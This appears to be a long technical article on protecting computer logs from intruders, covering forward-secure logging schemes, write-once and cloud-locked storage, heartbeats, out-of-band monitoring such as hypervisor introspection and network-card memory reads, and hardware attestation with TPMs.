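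Nitro replaces the standard audit system instead of extending it. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets small programs run inside the kernel after the kernel has checked that they are safe, so nobody has to modify the kernel itself. Three changes account for most of the improvement:

- Each processor core has its own key and tag, so cores don't have to wait for one another. On the 36-core test machines, the keys took up about 1.2 kilobytes, compared with 3.2 megabytes for the prepared keys in KennyLoggings. A smaller secret is harder to steal through indirect measurements of the machine.
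- Entries are much shorter. In the mail server test, an average entry took 24 bytes, compared with 850 in the standard audit system, so there is less data to tag.
- Entries can stay in memory longer. Once an entry has its tag, an intruder can't change it secretly wherever it is, so the machine can move entries to disk in large batches.

With these changes, Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems under heavy load and 2 to 10 times better with ordinary programs, such as a web browser and a database.

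The same tests show that protecting each entry can make a log less complete. eAudit, a fast logging system without cryptography, lost at most 5% of its entries in the seven heavy-load tests. When the researchers added Nitro's tags to eAudit without redesigning the rest, it lost 10% to 52%. Nitro itself lost at most 2.2%. An organisation that adds tags to its existing logging software should therefore measure how many entries it loses under load.

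A variant called Nitro-R saves more time by dropping an entry if the same process did exactly the same thing within the previous second. It removed 88% of redundant entries under heavy load and about 50% with ordinary programs. Investigators lose some detail about timing, and the log shows no gap where entries were dropped because Nitro-R drops them before tagging. Zhao and colleagues recommend the original version for banks, government and critical infrastructure.

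Another approach puts the cryptography in a protected part of the processor that even the kernel can't read. *Custos* (Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, 2020) describes a system of this kind that handled more than a million events a second and slowed demanding programs by 2% to 7%. The machines in a network also check one another's logs, so they can detect tampering almost immediately instead of waiting for an investigation. However, Custos appeared before the attack on the buffer, and Hoang and colleagues' conclusion about earlier systems would apply to it too.

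### Versions in use

Most Linux systems already include a form of forward-secure logging. They use systemd to start and manage other programs, and its log, the journal, has an optional feature called Forward Secure Sealing. The administrator creates a pair of keys, leaves the sealing key on the machine and keeps the verification key elsewhere. The machine regularly seals the journal with a tag and replaces the sealing key. By default it changes the key every 15 minutes rather than after each entry, so an intruder may be able to alter several minutes of entries from before the break-in. A shorter interval exposes fewer entries but takes more processor time.

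*Forward Secure Sealing for Audit Logs* records the Ghaf project's decision to adopt the feature. Ghaf divides a computer into several virtual machines, and its developers wanted to protect each one separately, so that an intruder in one could not forge the logs of another. They also required a way to check exported logs on a separate system. If the verification key stayed on the same machine, an intruder could use it to forge the seals.

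SealFS, a file system for Linux, works with any program that writes a log file, without changes to the program. The administrator first generates a large amount of random key material and keeps a copy elsewhere. Each time a program adds data to the log, SealFS authenticates the data with an unused part of the key material, then overwrites that part. Like the other designs, SealFS assumes that the intruder may eventually control everything on the machine, including the kernel.

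### Entries after the break-in

All of these schemes protect entries written before the intruder took control of the machine, but they cannot show whether later entries are true, because the intruder has the current key and can give false entries correct tags. An investigator who sees a log with no errors can conclude that nobody altered the protected entries from before the break-in, but still has to find out when the break-in happened. The log may not show this, since some attacks leave no entry. Schneier and Kelsey warn that a clever intruder could even add entries about a fake attack, hours after the real one. Investigators who believed those entries would trust several hours of earlier entries that the intruder had written.

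The schemes fit the working hypothesis, even though the log they protect is within the intruder's trust domain. The entries survive only if the intruder leaves them alone, but the first key or an old root survives in any case because it is stored elsewhere. That key or root can be very small. Schneier and Kelsey calculated that a machine without a network connection could register a new log with about 22 digits read over the telephone.

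A verifier with the first key can prove that the intruder destroyed part of the log, but can't use the key to recover the missing entries. Those entries survive only if the machine had already sent them to another system or to storage that doesn't allow deletion.

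## What do write-once and separately administered logs guarantee?

Write-once storage accepts new records but blocks changes and deletions for a set period. An investigator can therefore read log entries that an intruder would otherwise have deleted, instead of only proving that something is missing. The protection depends on what enforces it, such as the material of a disc, the software in a small device or a cloud provider. An intruder who gains control of the enforcement can still destroy the log.

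### Discs and drives

A recordable CD is physically write-once because the laser makes marks that no later command can undo. In *Maintaining the Forensic Viability of Logfiles*, Ceresini (2001) recommends that a collector write entries to write-once media as soon as they arrive. The original discs go into an archive, and investigators work from copies. Ceresini also suggests printing the most important entries on a printer beside the collector, since nobody can erase paper over a network.

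Ceresini also suggests an append-only file system, which is weaker. The collector's operating system blocks changes to existing entries, but an administrator of the collector can usually turn that restriction off.

Write-once USB sticks and memory cards are also on sale. Ahmad and colleagues found that a megabyte of log entries took 128 milliseconds to reach the stick and 24 to reach the card, compared with 4 for an ordinary solid-state drive. Someone also has to replace them by hand when they are full, which is awkward if the computer is in an employee's home. An administrator who wants to read the log remotely has to retrieve it through the computer, and if an intruder controls that computer, the administrator has no proof that it came from the write-once drive.

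### HardLog

HardLog, a device built by Ahmad and colleagues, is meant to avoid these problems. The prototype is a small computer with its own storage, built from $120 of parts, that plugs into the monitored machine by USB. It writes each new entry after the last one and tracks its position with a counter that only goes up, unless an administrator with the right cryptographic key resets it to reuse the space. The design includes backup power so that an intruder can't destroy the newest entries by cutting the device's power.

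The monitored machine pauses for eleven kinds of risky request to the kernel that are common in attacks, such as starting a program or changing a user's rights. Entries about 33 other, more routine kinds of request, such as reading a file, can stay briefly in a memory buffer.

The longest wait is 2*t* + *c*, where *t* is the time needed to send a full buffer and *c* is a small constant. It occurs when an entry arrives just after the machine starts sending a full buffer, so the entry waits for that transfer and then for its own. Sending one megabyte took about 6 milliseconds, so the limit is about 12 milliseconds plus the constant. In 1,000 trials with programs producing entries as fast as they could, the wait never reached 15 milliseconds. With a ten-megabyte buffer, it was up to 83 milliseconds.

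Ahmad and colleagues considered 15 milliseconds short enough because the attacks they knew of took hundreds. In a later test, however, a simple attack tampered with a log in about 5 milliseconds. So an intruder who takes over the kernel through a routine request could still remove the last few entries.

HardLog slowed eight ordinary programs by an average of 6.3%, compared with 9.5% for the standard Linux audit system, which does not protect its log. The slowdown varied widely between programs. Redis, an in-memory database that makes many small requests, ran 48% slower with HardLog and 64% slower with the standard system.

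HardLog also withstands flooding, which can make an ordinary collector overwrite its oldest entries. When the device is nearly full, it stops accepting new entries, and the machine pauses any program that would produce one until the administrator frees space. An attacker could use this to halt the machine, but not to erase the log. At a gigabyte of entries a day, 64 gigabytes of storage would last about two months.

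The device's only connection runs through the compromised machine, so the intruder can block the administrator's requests to read the log until someone recovers the machine or fetches the device. The design also assumes that the intruder is remote and doesn't have the administrator's key. It would not stop an insider who holds that key for their job.

### Locks on cloud storage

Cloud providers offer write-once storage as a setting. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes Amazon's version, which lets a customer lock each stored file for a chosen period in one of two modes.

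In governance mode, most users can't delete the file, but anyone with a special permission can override the lock to delete the file or change the lock itself. Amazon's web console requests this override by default, so a user with the permission can delete a locked file there as if it were unlocked. An intruder who steals that user's credentials can delete it too.

In compliance mode, no user can delete a locked file before its lock expires, not even the "root user", Amazon's term for the owner of the cloud account. Users can extend the lock but not shorten it or change its mode. A change to the retention policies like Nickolas Sharp's would not have removed logs already locked this way. The only way to delete a locked file early is to delete the whole account. An organisation should therefore keep its locked logs in a different account from the machines they describe, and that account should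 have a different owner.

Amazon also offers legal holds, which have no end date. They are useful when nobody knows how long an ongoing investigation will last.

| Protection | Who can remove it early |
|---|---|
| Governance mode | Any user with the override permission |
| Compliance mode | Nobody, except by deleting the whole account |
| Legal hold | Any user with permission to place and remove holds |

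A lock protects one version of a file. If someone uploads another file with the same name, the storage keeps both. An ordinary delete request appears to succeed, but it only adds a marker that hides the locked version. An intruder, or an investigator who doesn't list the older versions, may therefore believe the log is gone.

The lock on an individual file also overrides the default for the storage area. If a server has permission to set locks on the logs it uploads, an intruder on that server could presumably give new logs a lock of only a day. The customer can prevent this by setting a minimum lock period for the whole storage area.

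### Who controls the collector

A remote collector protects logs only if an intruder who controls the machines sending them can't then take over the collector. Ceresini recommends using the collector for nothing else, giving access only to the staff directly responsible for it, and banning shared accounts. Ideally, those staff would log in at the collector's own keyboard with two-factor authentication. Ceresini also suggests a separate network for log traffic.

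A separate password achieves little if the intruder can reset it. If the collector's administrator can recover a forgotten password by email, an intruder who controls the company's mail server can request a new password and read the reply. The same problem arises if one central directory grants administrator rights on both the servers and the collector, or if both run on the same hypervisor. Someone who can restore the collector from a backup can also remove everything it has recorded since that backup.

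If one person administers both the servers and the log collector, the collector offers no protection against that person, even if the two systems use different passwords. A company too small to divide the work could use a compliance lock, provided someone else owns the account, or send copies of its logs to an outside company. *Forensic Readiness* (Tan, 2001) recommends considering an outside company, since an independent copy strongly supports whatever investigators find on a compromised machine.

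Write-once storage preserves false entries as well as genuine ones, but it also records when each file arrived. An intruder who invents an explanation a week after the break-in can't make it look as if it arrived before.

### A rule for stockbrokers

In 1997, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, adopted the electronic part of its Rule 17a-4. It required brokers who kept electronic records to keep them only on write-once storage, where nobody could rewrite or erase them. The SEC (2022) later explained that it had meant the rule to suit any technology but had optical discs in mind.

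*Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, a current US federal regulation published in the eCFR, requires brokers to keep some records for six years and others, including business correspondence, for three. Their systems must automatically verify that the storage process is complete and accurate, and there must be a backup set or an equivalent safeguard.

One brokerage firm told the SEC that its write-once storage was expensive to build and maintain and served only to comply with the rule. Another said that write-once records were hard to search, so the SEC's examiners usually asked for data from the ordinary business systems instead. The SEC accepted much of this criticism. Since 2023, brokers have been able to replace write-once storage with an audit trail that records every change and deletion so that the original can be recreated.

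Trade associations wanted the rule to require only appropriate systems and controls. The SEC refused because an examiner couldn't check compliance with such a rule against a specific result. With an audit trail, the examiner can ask the broker to produce the original version of a changed record.

An audit trail probably doesn't protect records as well as write-once storage does against an intruder with administrator rights, although the SEC said it had designed the trail to give the same level of protection. The software can record only the changes that pass through it, and someone who controls the underlying storage could alter a record and its trail together. The rule requires the trail to ensure that records are authentic, but it doesn't require separate administrators. The SEC also acknowledged that its staff would ask for the write-once copy if they suspected alteration, but a broker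 that relies only on an audit trail may not have one.

The amendment loosened another safeguard. Brokers previously had to engage an outside party who could download their records and promised to help regulators obtain them. A senior executive of the firm can now make that promise instead.

### How long a silence can go unnoticed

If a collector receives nothing from a server, the server may be idle, broken or under an intruder's control. Sequence numbers reveal a gap between two messages, but not messages lost after the last one received. Tan wanted the syslog protocol to include heartbeats, which are messages that a machine sends at regular intervals even when nothing has happened, so that a collector could be used to check whether every machine was still reporting.

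Suppose a server sends a heartbeat every 60 seconds and each takes up to 5 seconds to arrive. The collector raises an alarm when three in a row are overdue, so that one lost message doesn't trigger it. The server sends a heartbeat at 02:10:00, and the forwarder stops immediately afterwards. The 02:11, 02:12 and 02:13 heartbeats don't arrive, and the alarm sounds at 02:13:05, 185 seconds after the forwarder stopped. If the forwarder had stopped just before 02:11:00, the alarm would have sounded at the same moment, 125 seconds after the stop.

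If a system sends a heartbeat every *h*, each heartbeat can arrive up to *d* late, and the alarm goes off after *k* missing heartbeats, the silence lasts between (*k* − 1)*h* + *d* and *kh* + *d* before anyone is alerted.

If the forwarder starts again at 02:12:30, the 02:13 heartbeat arrives and no alarm sounds. The collector can still find the gap if each heartbeat includes the number of the latest log entry. For example, if the 02:10 heartbeat gave the number 5,203, the 02:13 heartbeat gives 5,260 and no entries arrived in between, 57 entries are missing. With both methods, a complete silence can go unnoticed for at most 185 seconds, compared with up to a day under Ceresini's recommendation of daily checks on logging equipment. Sending heartbeats more often or sounding the alarm after fewer missed heartbeats would reduce this limit, but would also cause more false alarms.

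This limit applies to crashes, network faults and intruders who can only block messages. An intruder with administrator rights on the server can keep the heartbeats going and discard entries before the machine numbers them. The collector then receives an unbroken series from a machine that appears to be working normally. With forward security, the intruder still can't forge entries numbered before the break-in.

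### Gaps without an intruder

In September 2024, Microsoft lost some of its customers' security logs. A bug stopped some of its internal monitoring programs from uploading log data properly between 2 and 19 September, according to a customer notice quoted by Business Insider. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the gaps affected products including Entra, which manages logins, and Sentinel, which customers use to look for attacks. Microsoft said that the bug was unrelated to any security compromise and that it had fixed the problem by reversing a change to the service.

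M365 Admin's *Multiple Services*, an account of Microsoft's incident review, says that Microsoft detected the bug on 5 September. Microsoft introduced a temporary workaround that may have delayed some logs and kept looking for the cause. Microsoft said it had told all affected customers, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data and said nobody had notified them.

A customer investigating a suspicious login from those weeks can't treat a missing entry as a sign of tampering or as evidence that the login never happened. Copying the logs to locked storage would not have helped, because the missing entries never reached the customer.

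Cloudflare (2024), whose network carries traffic for many websites, also lost about 55% of the logs it should have delivered to customers during roughly three and a half hours on 14 November 2024. Some heartbeats may still get through during a partial loss, so sequence numbers are a better way to detect the missing logs.

*New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) describes a much longer gap, nine months of incomplete data in one of Microsoft's Defender security products. Microsoft fixed the fault on 30 November 2025 but did not disclose it until 16 March 2026, so anyone who relied on the data before then had no notice that some of it was missing. Office 365 for IT Pros argues that either nobody was monitoring the data flow properly or nobody acted on the warnings.

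Sometimes the system never creates an entry. Datadog Security Labs found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, did not log certain administrative actions from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. These included changes to who could use an agent and to the agent's logging. Microsoft corrected this by 5 October, but Datadog later found that two of the four kinds of event it had reported were again not logged reliably.

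Before concluding from a gap in a log that someone tampered with it, an investigator should check whether the provider had a fault at the time. A known fault doesn't rule out an intruder, but it makes the gap much weaker evidence of one.

### Keeping logs long enough

When a lock expires, the file can be deleted again. In an intrusion as long as the average BRICKSTORM case, a 90-day lock on the first day's log would expire many months before anyone noticed the intruder. By then, the intruder or the organisation's own clean-up routine may have deleted the log. The working hypothesis must therefore include a time limit. A trace is safe only while the intruder has no rights over the place where it is stored.

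Longer retention requires more storage. Ahmad and colleagues cite figures of up to a gigabyte of detailed logs per machine per day, so a thousand machines could produce 400 terabytes in 400 days. In a HardLog test, a gigabyte compressed to about 30 megabytes, which would reduce the 400 terabytes to 12. Real logs may compress less well, because the test included a program that repeatedly made the same request. Tan suggests moving older logs to offline backups and keeping only summaries readily available.

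Tan also says that opponents in a lawsuit may use an organisation's logs against it, which is a reason to keep less. Tan thinks the right retention period could be anything from no time to seven years, depending on the law and the organisation's tolerance for this risk.

Logs can also reveal what employees and customers do. Sending them to an outside company protects them from the organisation's own administrators but exposes that information to more people. The outside company may also attract attackers. Tan proposes sending out general system and firewall logs but keeping more revealing ones, such as internal network monitoring records, in-house.

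Write-once storage can conflict with a duty to delete personal data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation bars organisations from keeping such data longer than necessary, and lets people demand its erasure in some circumstances. Exceptions include data that European or national law requires the organisation to keep, and data it needs for a legal claim. Even if no exception applies, the organisation can't erase a file under a compliance lock without deleting the whole account.

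The simplest precaution is to choose a justified retention period before locking anything. Amazon lets customers set a maximum period as well as a minimum, so that nobody can lock a file for decades by mistake. An organisation can also leave names out of the locked log. According to the Federal Register (2022), the SEC's rule lets audit trails use a unique identifier instead of the name of the person who changed a record. If the organisation stores the list matching identifiers to names elsewhere, it can delete a name without changing the log.

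Another method is to encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy the key when the data must be deleted. Both methods let an intruder damage the evidence without altering the locked log. Deleting the list of names can prevent investigators from identifying people in the log, and destroying the keys can make its contents unreadable. The list and the keys therefore need the same separate administration as the log.

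## What can be recorded from outside the machine?

Write-once storage can preserve only what a server sends, so investigators also need a record that the server doesn't write. Out-of-band telemetry is such a record because it comes from a component outside the trust domain of the machine it describes, such as a router, a storage device with its own processor or a telephone company's billing system.

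### Printers on the incoming lines

*Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes an accounting error that Clifford Stoll investigated at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in August 1986. The error came from a user account that someone had created without a billing address. The staff removed the account, but then noticed someone with administrator rights trying to change the accounting records. They attached printers and recorders to every incoming line, and within a few days they had a printout of every key the intruder pressed. The printout showed how he had exploited a bug in a text editor to become administrator.

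The intruder switched off accounting and audit logs wherever possible. He disconnected if he saw a system manager logged in, and he searched the staff's email for signs that they had noticed him. He found no sign of the printers, because they copied the signal on the line and ran no software on the computer. The staff discussed the case by phone or in person and sent a few false emails for him to read. If he had learned about the printers, he could not have erased the printouts, but he could have stopped using those lines.

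Over ten months, Stoll's group watched the intruder attack about 450 computers and get into more than 30. The equipment captured nearly all of his sessions at the laboratory, but he reached some sites by other routes, and Stoll could only infer those visits.

### Network traffic

A modern version of Stoll's printers is a sensor that copies every packet passing through a switch or router. Few organisations can store that much data for long, so many rely on flow records instead. A flow record summarises one connection by listing the two network addresses, the port numbers (which suggest the type of service), the start and end times, and the number of packets and bytes. The record of a transfer of several gigabytes takes up well under a kilobyte.

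Stoll could read the intruder's passwords, commands and search terms because they were sent as plain text. Most traffic is now encrypted, and a sensor records which machines communicated, when and how much, and often the name of the website, but not the commands or files. The current version of TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, uses temporary keys for each connection, so investigators can't decrypt an old recording even if they later obtain the server's permanent key. Some organisations decrypt traffic at a gateway to inspect it, but an intruder who takes over the gateway can read it too.

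Timing can be useful evidence even without the contents of the traffic. When Stoll's intruder copied files, the staff measured how long the acknowledgements took to return and compared this with the delays to sites at various distances. The result suggested he was overseas, as did the German words he sometimes used as passwords, but the staff were so sure he was a local student that both clues baffled them.

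Garfinkel and Rosenblum, in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, point out that a network monitor can't observe anything inside a machine, and that an intruder can shape traffic to make its effect on the machine hard to work out. If the monitor crashes or can't keep up, traffic usually continues unrecorded. To defeat the monitor, an intruder has to overload it, take over the sensor or its stored records, or use a path that bypasses it. For example, two virtual machines on the same physical server may exchange data that never reaches a router.

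### Inspecting a machine from the hypervisor

In 2003, Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed virtual machine introspection, which means examining a virtual machine's memory and processor state from the hypervisor. They wanted a monitor as isolated as a network sensor, but with nearly as good a view of the machine as a program running on it. They built a prototype, Livewire, by modifying the commercial hypervisor VMware. Livewire could read all of the virtual machine's memory, pause the machine and detect attempts to change protected parts of memory.

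It had six checks. Four ran at intervals, including one that searched memory for known malicious code. Another, the lie detector, compared two views of the system, as GhostBuster did. It logged in to the virtual machine, used ordinary programs to list the running processes, and checked that list against the kernel's records in memory. The other two responded to specific events, such as an attempt to overwrite the kernel's code.

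The researchers tried Livewire on publicly available rootkits, backdoors, a worm and a packet sniffer. The lie detector was especially effective against rootkits because they all hid processes, and the memory check stopped every kernel backdoor from installing itself. The search for known code raised a few false alarms at first because some of its search terms were too general. The checks that waited for events caused no measurable slowdown while nothing triggered them. The others slowed a large file copy, and the slowdown generally grew when they ran more often.

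An intruder with administrator rights inside the virtual machine can't switch off such a monitor, but one who has taken over the hypervisor can. Mandiant's clients have reason to fear such a takeover. Garfinkel and Rosenblum thought a hypervisor would be hard to break into because it is simple, and cited research hypervisors with around 30,000 lines of code. Twenty years later, *Remote Direct Memory Introspection* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2023) described hypervisors as having millions of lines of code, in which people continually find new flaws.

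Researchers disagree about whether an intruder can detect the monitoring. According to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026), organisations often choose to monitor from outside because this is difficult to detect from inside the virtual machine. Garfinkel and Rosenblum thought it almost impossible to hide a hypervisor, and warned that small delays could reveal the monitor's activity. But so many servers are now virtual machines that an intruder who finds a hypervisor learns little about whether anyone is watching.

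### The semantic gap

A monitor in the hypervisor can read a machine's memory, but only as raw bytes, with nothing to indicate what they represent. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) describes the semantic gap as a mismatch between the low-level state that an outside monitor observes and the higher-level concepts people use to write security rules. For example, a rule might forbid unfamiliar programs from running with administrator rights, but to apply it, the monitor must first work out which bytes represent programs and their rights.

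Liu and colleagues show how a monitor can list the processes on a Linux machine from outside. The monitor needs the address of the first process record and the exact layout of such records in that version of the kernel. Each record contains the address of the next, so the monitor reads them in turn until it gets back to the start. In each record, it reads the process number from a fixed position and follows another address to find out which rights the process has. If the monitor has the layout for a different kernel version, the results may be nonsense.

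An intruder who controls the kernel can exploit the monitor's assumptions. Garfinkel and Rosenblum describe attacks in which the kernel switches to a new function table while the monitor keeps checking the old, unaltered one. An intruder could also arrange records in a loop so that the monitor never finishes reading them, or plant malformed data that exploits a flaw in the monitor. Livewire prevented changes to some important kernel structures but left many others unprotected. A monitor outside the intruder's trust domain makes genuine records of memory, but an investigator may still misinterpret them.

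*Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (2025) uses machine learning to interpret memory, and tests the approach on copies of OpenSSH's memory. OpenSSH is a program for encrypted remote logins. Interpreting memory better would partly make up for what encryption hides from network sensors, because a machine has to decrypt data before using it.

Network evidence has a semantic gap too, because a large upload at night could be a backup or a theft. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* mentions research in which different layers of network software interpreted the same data differently. A sensor may therefore interpret a packet differently from the machine that receives it.

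### Replaying an intrusion

ReVirt, a system from 2002, recorded enough to replay a virtual machine's execution exactly. Its logger ran beneath the virtual machine. Most of what a computer does follows from its previous state, so the logger recorded only inputs from outside, such as keystrokes and network messages, and the exact instruction at which each interruption occurred. To replay an intrusion, an administrator started from an earlier copy of the disk, and ReVirt supplied the same inputs at the same points.

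*Cooperative ReVirt*, a follow-up paper, explains that the administrator can then examine the complete contents of memory, the processor's registers and the disk at any instruction before, during or after the attack. The replay also recreates data that the intruder erased, such as an encryption key that was in memory for a second.

To test ReVirt, the researchers put an old flaw back into Linux that an attacker could exploit only if certain operations happened in a particular order. They broke in, modified a system program and added a backdoor. ReVirt reproduced the whole attack, and the researchers could stop the replay after each step to examine the machine.

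Logging slowed the test programs by at most 8%. The virtual machine itself did not noticeably slow calculations or office work, but it slowed programs that used the kernel heavily by 13% to 58%. A day of one researcher's ordinary work produced 0.2 gigabytes of log. The log of a program that constantly fetched files over the network would have filled a 120-gigabyte disk in three to four months. If the machine that sent the files also ran ReVirt, the receiver would not need to log them, because replaying the sender would produce them again.

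ReVirt could not replay a virtual machine with several processors sharing memory, because it did not record the order in which the processors accessed that memory. This is a serious limitation now that almost every server has several processor cores. An intruder who took over the operating system underneath the virtual machine could also have stopped the logging.

### Reading memory from the network card

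Hypervisor monitors take processor time from other programs, and they don't work on servers without a hypervisor. Liu and colleagues built a system, RDMI, that moves the monitoring off the server. It uses a type of network card that can read memory without involving the server's processor, and a programmable switch that determines which address to read next.

RDMI completed the same checks 9 to 58 times as fast as LibVMI, a widely used hypervisor tool. When monitoring 32 virtual machines, LibVMI used 10 to 14 of the server's 24 processor cores and reduced the output of a database and a web server by 20% to 60%. RDMI used no cores and reduced output by at most 5.6%.

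A slower monitor can also miss changes that a rootkit makes briefly and then reverses. The researchers built a rootkit that repeatedly altered the rights of certain processes and changed them back. Above 50 changes a second, LibVMI caught only about 20% of them, while RDMI still caught every change at 200 a second.

However, a network card can't read everything. It can miss the newest data, which may still be in the processor's cache instead of main memory. It also can't read the processor's registers, and an advanced intruder could change one of them to make the operating system use different memory tables from those the card reads. Many servers also have a component that translates the addresses cards request, and an intruder could set it up to mislead RDMI. The researchers turned this component off in their tests.

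In *BlueGuard*, Orenbach, Ailabouni and colleagues (2025) monitor servers from a data processing unit, a network card that has its own processors and is physically isolated from the server. It doesn't need a hypervisor to inspect a server, and unlike Livewire it can inspect the hypervisor itself. The researchers report that it detected threats 4.3 times as fast as earlier work and could monitor tens of virtual machines at once without slowing the server. Most of them work for NVIDIA, which makes the card and already offers a similar service. That service takes information only from kernel structures, to protect privacy, according to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*. An intruder would have to take over the card to stop the monitoring.

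Confidential virtual machines are harder to inspect from outside. Their hardware stops the hypervisor from reading their memory, which prevents the cloud provider from spying on customers but also prevents the hypervisor from finding a rootkit. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that runs a language model in such a machine. An intruder with a rootkit could steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the same protection would hide the theft.

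RealmEye inspects the virtual machine from a small trusted program that Arm processors isolate from both the virtual machine and the hypervisor. The program can control when it scans, so a malicious hypervisor can't signal the rootkit to restore the kernel's normal appearance first. In a test on simulated hardware, RealmEye detected a real rootkit that hid processes.

### Storage that keeps old versions

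An ordinary disk carries out whatever the operating system requests. In *Self-Securing Storage*, Strunk, Goodson and colleagues built a storage server on the assumption that an intruder may control the computers using it. Whenever any file changes, the server keeps the previous version for a guaranteed period, so no one has to decide in advance which files are evidence. During that period, an investigator can recover lines the intruder removed from a log file, or hacking tools the intruder stored on the disk and later deleted. The server also logs every request, including requests to read.

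The basic work this protection requires slowed the system by less than 13% compared with similar unprotected storage, and the log of requests accounted for 1% to 3%. How far back the versions go depends on the storage space and how much the server writes. With 10 gigabytes for old versions, a server that writes 143 megabytes a day has about 70 days of history, and one that writes a gigabyte a day has 10 days.

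An intruder who can't delete old versions may try to displace them by writing enormous amounts of data. Like flooding a collector, this requires no rights over the records. If the device discarded the oldest versions to make room, the intruder would destroy evidence. If it stopped keeping versions, investigators couldn't reconstruct what the intruder did next. If it refused new data, as HardLog does, all users would have to stop work. Strunk and colleagues chose to slow down any computer that writes suspiciously large amounts, so that an administrator has time to intervene, though they admit that no solution is perfect.

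The storage device doesn't record anything that stays in memory or only crosses the network. If the operating system encrypts files before storing them, the old versions can't be read without the key. The log may also list the wrong computer as the source of a request if the network protocol doesn't verify the sender. To erase the history, an intruder would have to break into the device's firmware or obtain its administrator's key. The researchers suggest that certain commands could require someone to flip a switch on the device.

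Strunk, Goodson and colleagues later proposed, in *Intrusion Detection, Diagnosis, and Recovery with Self-Securing Storage* (2002), that the device also watch for suspicious requests. For instance, a program that normally only adds lines to a log has little reason to rewrite old ones.

### The cloud control plane

A cloud service's control plane can log the requests it receives, usually with the account, time and network address. If an intruder uses the control plane to copy a virtual machine's disk, this log should contain the request even if the machine's own logs don't. But the control plane's log doesn't show which programs ran inside a machine or which files they opened.

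An intruder who finds a cloud key on a machine may be able to turn off the customer's log of cloud activity, but the provider may keep a copy that the customer can't change. Amazon, for example, keeps a 90-day history of management requests that no customer can edit or delete, so an intruder would have to break into Amazon itself to alter it. This history leaves out requests to read individual stored files, which Amazon logs only if the customer turns on that option and pays for it. Without that option, the customer may be able to prove that an intruder gained access to a storage area, but not what the intruder read there.

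### Records that other organisations hold

To find Stoll's intruder, investigators had to trace his connection back through several organisations. They first reached a defence contractor in Virginia, whose modems let outsiders make long-distance calls. The contractor's phone bills listed hundreds of short calls all over the United States. The intruder had no rights over the phone company's billing records. Stoll matched the calls with audit logs at other sites and found further dates, times and targets. The attacks had begun many months before the laboratory noticed anything.

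After the contractor restricted its modems, the intruder came in by other routes. Tymnet, whose data network he used, could supply the calling address within seconds, which pointed to universities in Germany. He had gained administrator rights at one of them, in Bremen, and switched off the accounting there, but this did not affect Tymnet's information.

The last step was to identify the caller's telephone line. No record of it existed yet, so technicians had to trace it while he was connected, and he seldom stayed for more than a few minutes. The laboratory's staff therefore invented documents about a missile defence programme and left them on a computer for him to find. He spent more than an hour reading them, which gave the technicians enough time.

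Records like these are usually narrow. A phone bill shows the number, time and length of a call, but not what the caller did. Investigators may need a court order to get the records, and they have to ask before the organisation deletes them. They also can't rely on others to report an attack. The intruder tried to enter hundreds of computers, but only five sites contacted the laboratory about an attempted break-in. Still, an intruder who wanted to remove all the evidence would have to break into every organisation along the route.

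### Comparing two incomplete records

Suppose a server logs each outgoing connection and the program that made it. A router with separate administrators keeps flow records of the same traffic. One night, the two records contain the following:

| Server's log | Router's flow records |
|---|---|
| 02:00:04, backup program connects to the backup server | 02:00:03, 1.2 GB sent to the backup server |
| No entry | 02:14:22, 3.8 GB sent to an unfamiliar outside address |
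| 02:31:10, update program connects to the software supplier | 02:31:09, 40 MB received from the software supplier |

The server's log shows a quiet night with nothing unusual. The flow records show a large encrypted upload, which could be a new backup service. An investigator has to compare the two to learn that the server made a connection it should have logged but didn't. The times of the other two connections match to within a second in both records, so the clocks agree and the logging worked before and after the upload. This suggests that someone suppressed the entry, although neither record shows which data left the server.

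The clocks on a computer and on an outside recorder often disagree. At Stoll's laboratory, the computers' clocks had drifted by several minutes and the network recorder's by several hours. When this happens, an investigator has to use events that appear in both records to line them up before looking for missing events.

Log entries can also go missing by accident. If a log loses one entry in a thousand and the server makes 2,000 connections a day, about two connections a day will have no entry even without an intruder. An organisation should therefore measure its normal rate of mismatches and give more weight to mismatches that involve a large transfer or an unfamiliar address.

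The opposite mismatch, a log entry without a flow record, might mean that someone fabricated the entry, or that the router missed a real connection because, like many routers, it examines only a sample of packets. If a router samples one packet in a thousand at random, it will miss a connection of ten packets 99% of the time. A 3.8-gigabyte upload takes roughly 2.7 million packets, so the router would sample about 2,700 of them and almost certainly record the connection.

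The comparison works only if the intruder can't alter both records. Even then, an intruder who knows about the flow records could add a false entry to the server's log that attributes the upload to the update program. The two records would then agree, and the investigator would need a third, such as the software supplier's list of its network addresses, to show that the entry is false.

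## Can hardware prove what software was running?

The collectors, storage devices and network cards that keep evidence out of an intruder's reach are computers too, and someone could have replaced their software. A device can't rule this out by checking itself, because malicious software can report that nothing is wrong, as it did on the Ivanti gateways. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay) calls this the "Lying Endpoint" problem and addresses it with remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about the software a device has loaded and a separate machine checks it.

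### The trusted platform module

A trusted platform module, or TPM, is a security chip, or an equivalent function inside the processor, found in most modern PCs and many servers. It has private keys that never leave it, and between 8 and 24 platform configuration registers, or PCRs, each of which holds one hash. Even with administrator rights, software can't write a value of its choice into the registers that record how the machine started. It can only extend a register:

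PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ measurement)

A measurement is the hash of a program or its settings. The register holds the latest hash in a hash chain, and it lets an intruder add to the chain but not rewrite it.

In a measured boot, each piece of start-up software hashes the next piece and extends a register with the result before starting it. It also records that piece in an event log. An intruder could edit the log, which is in ordinary memory, but anyone who knows the register's value can recompute that value from the log and notice a mismatch. *PCR Boot Events*, a page in the documentation of the VPN program strongSwan, shows an Ubuntu machine's log with 136 such measurements, spread over at most eleven registers.

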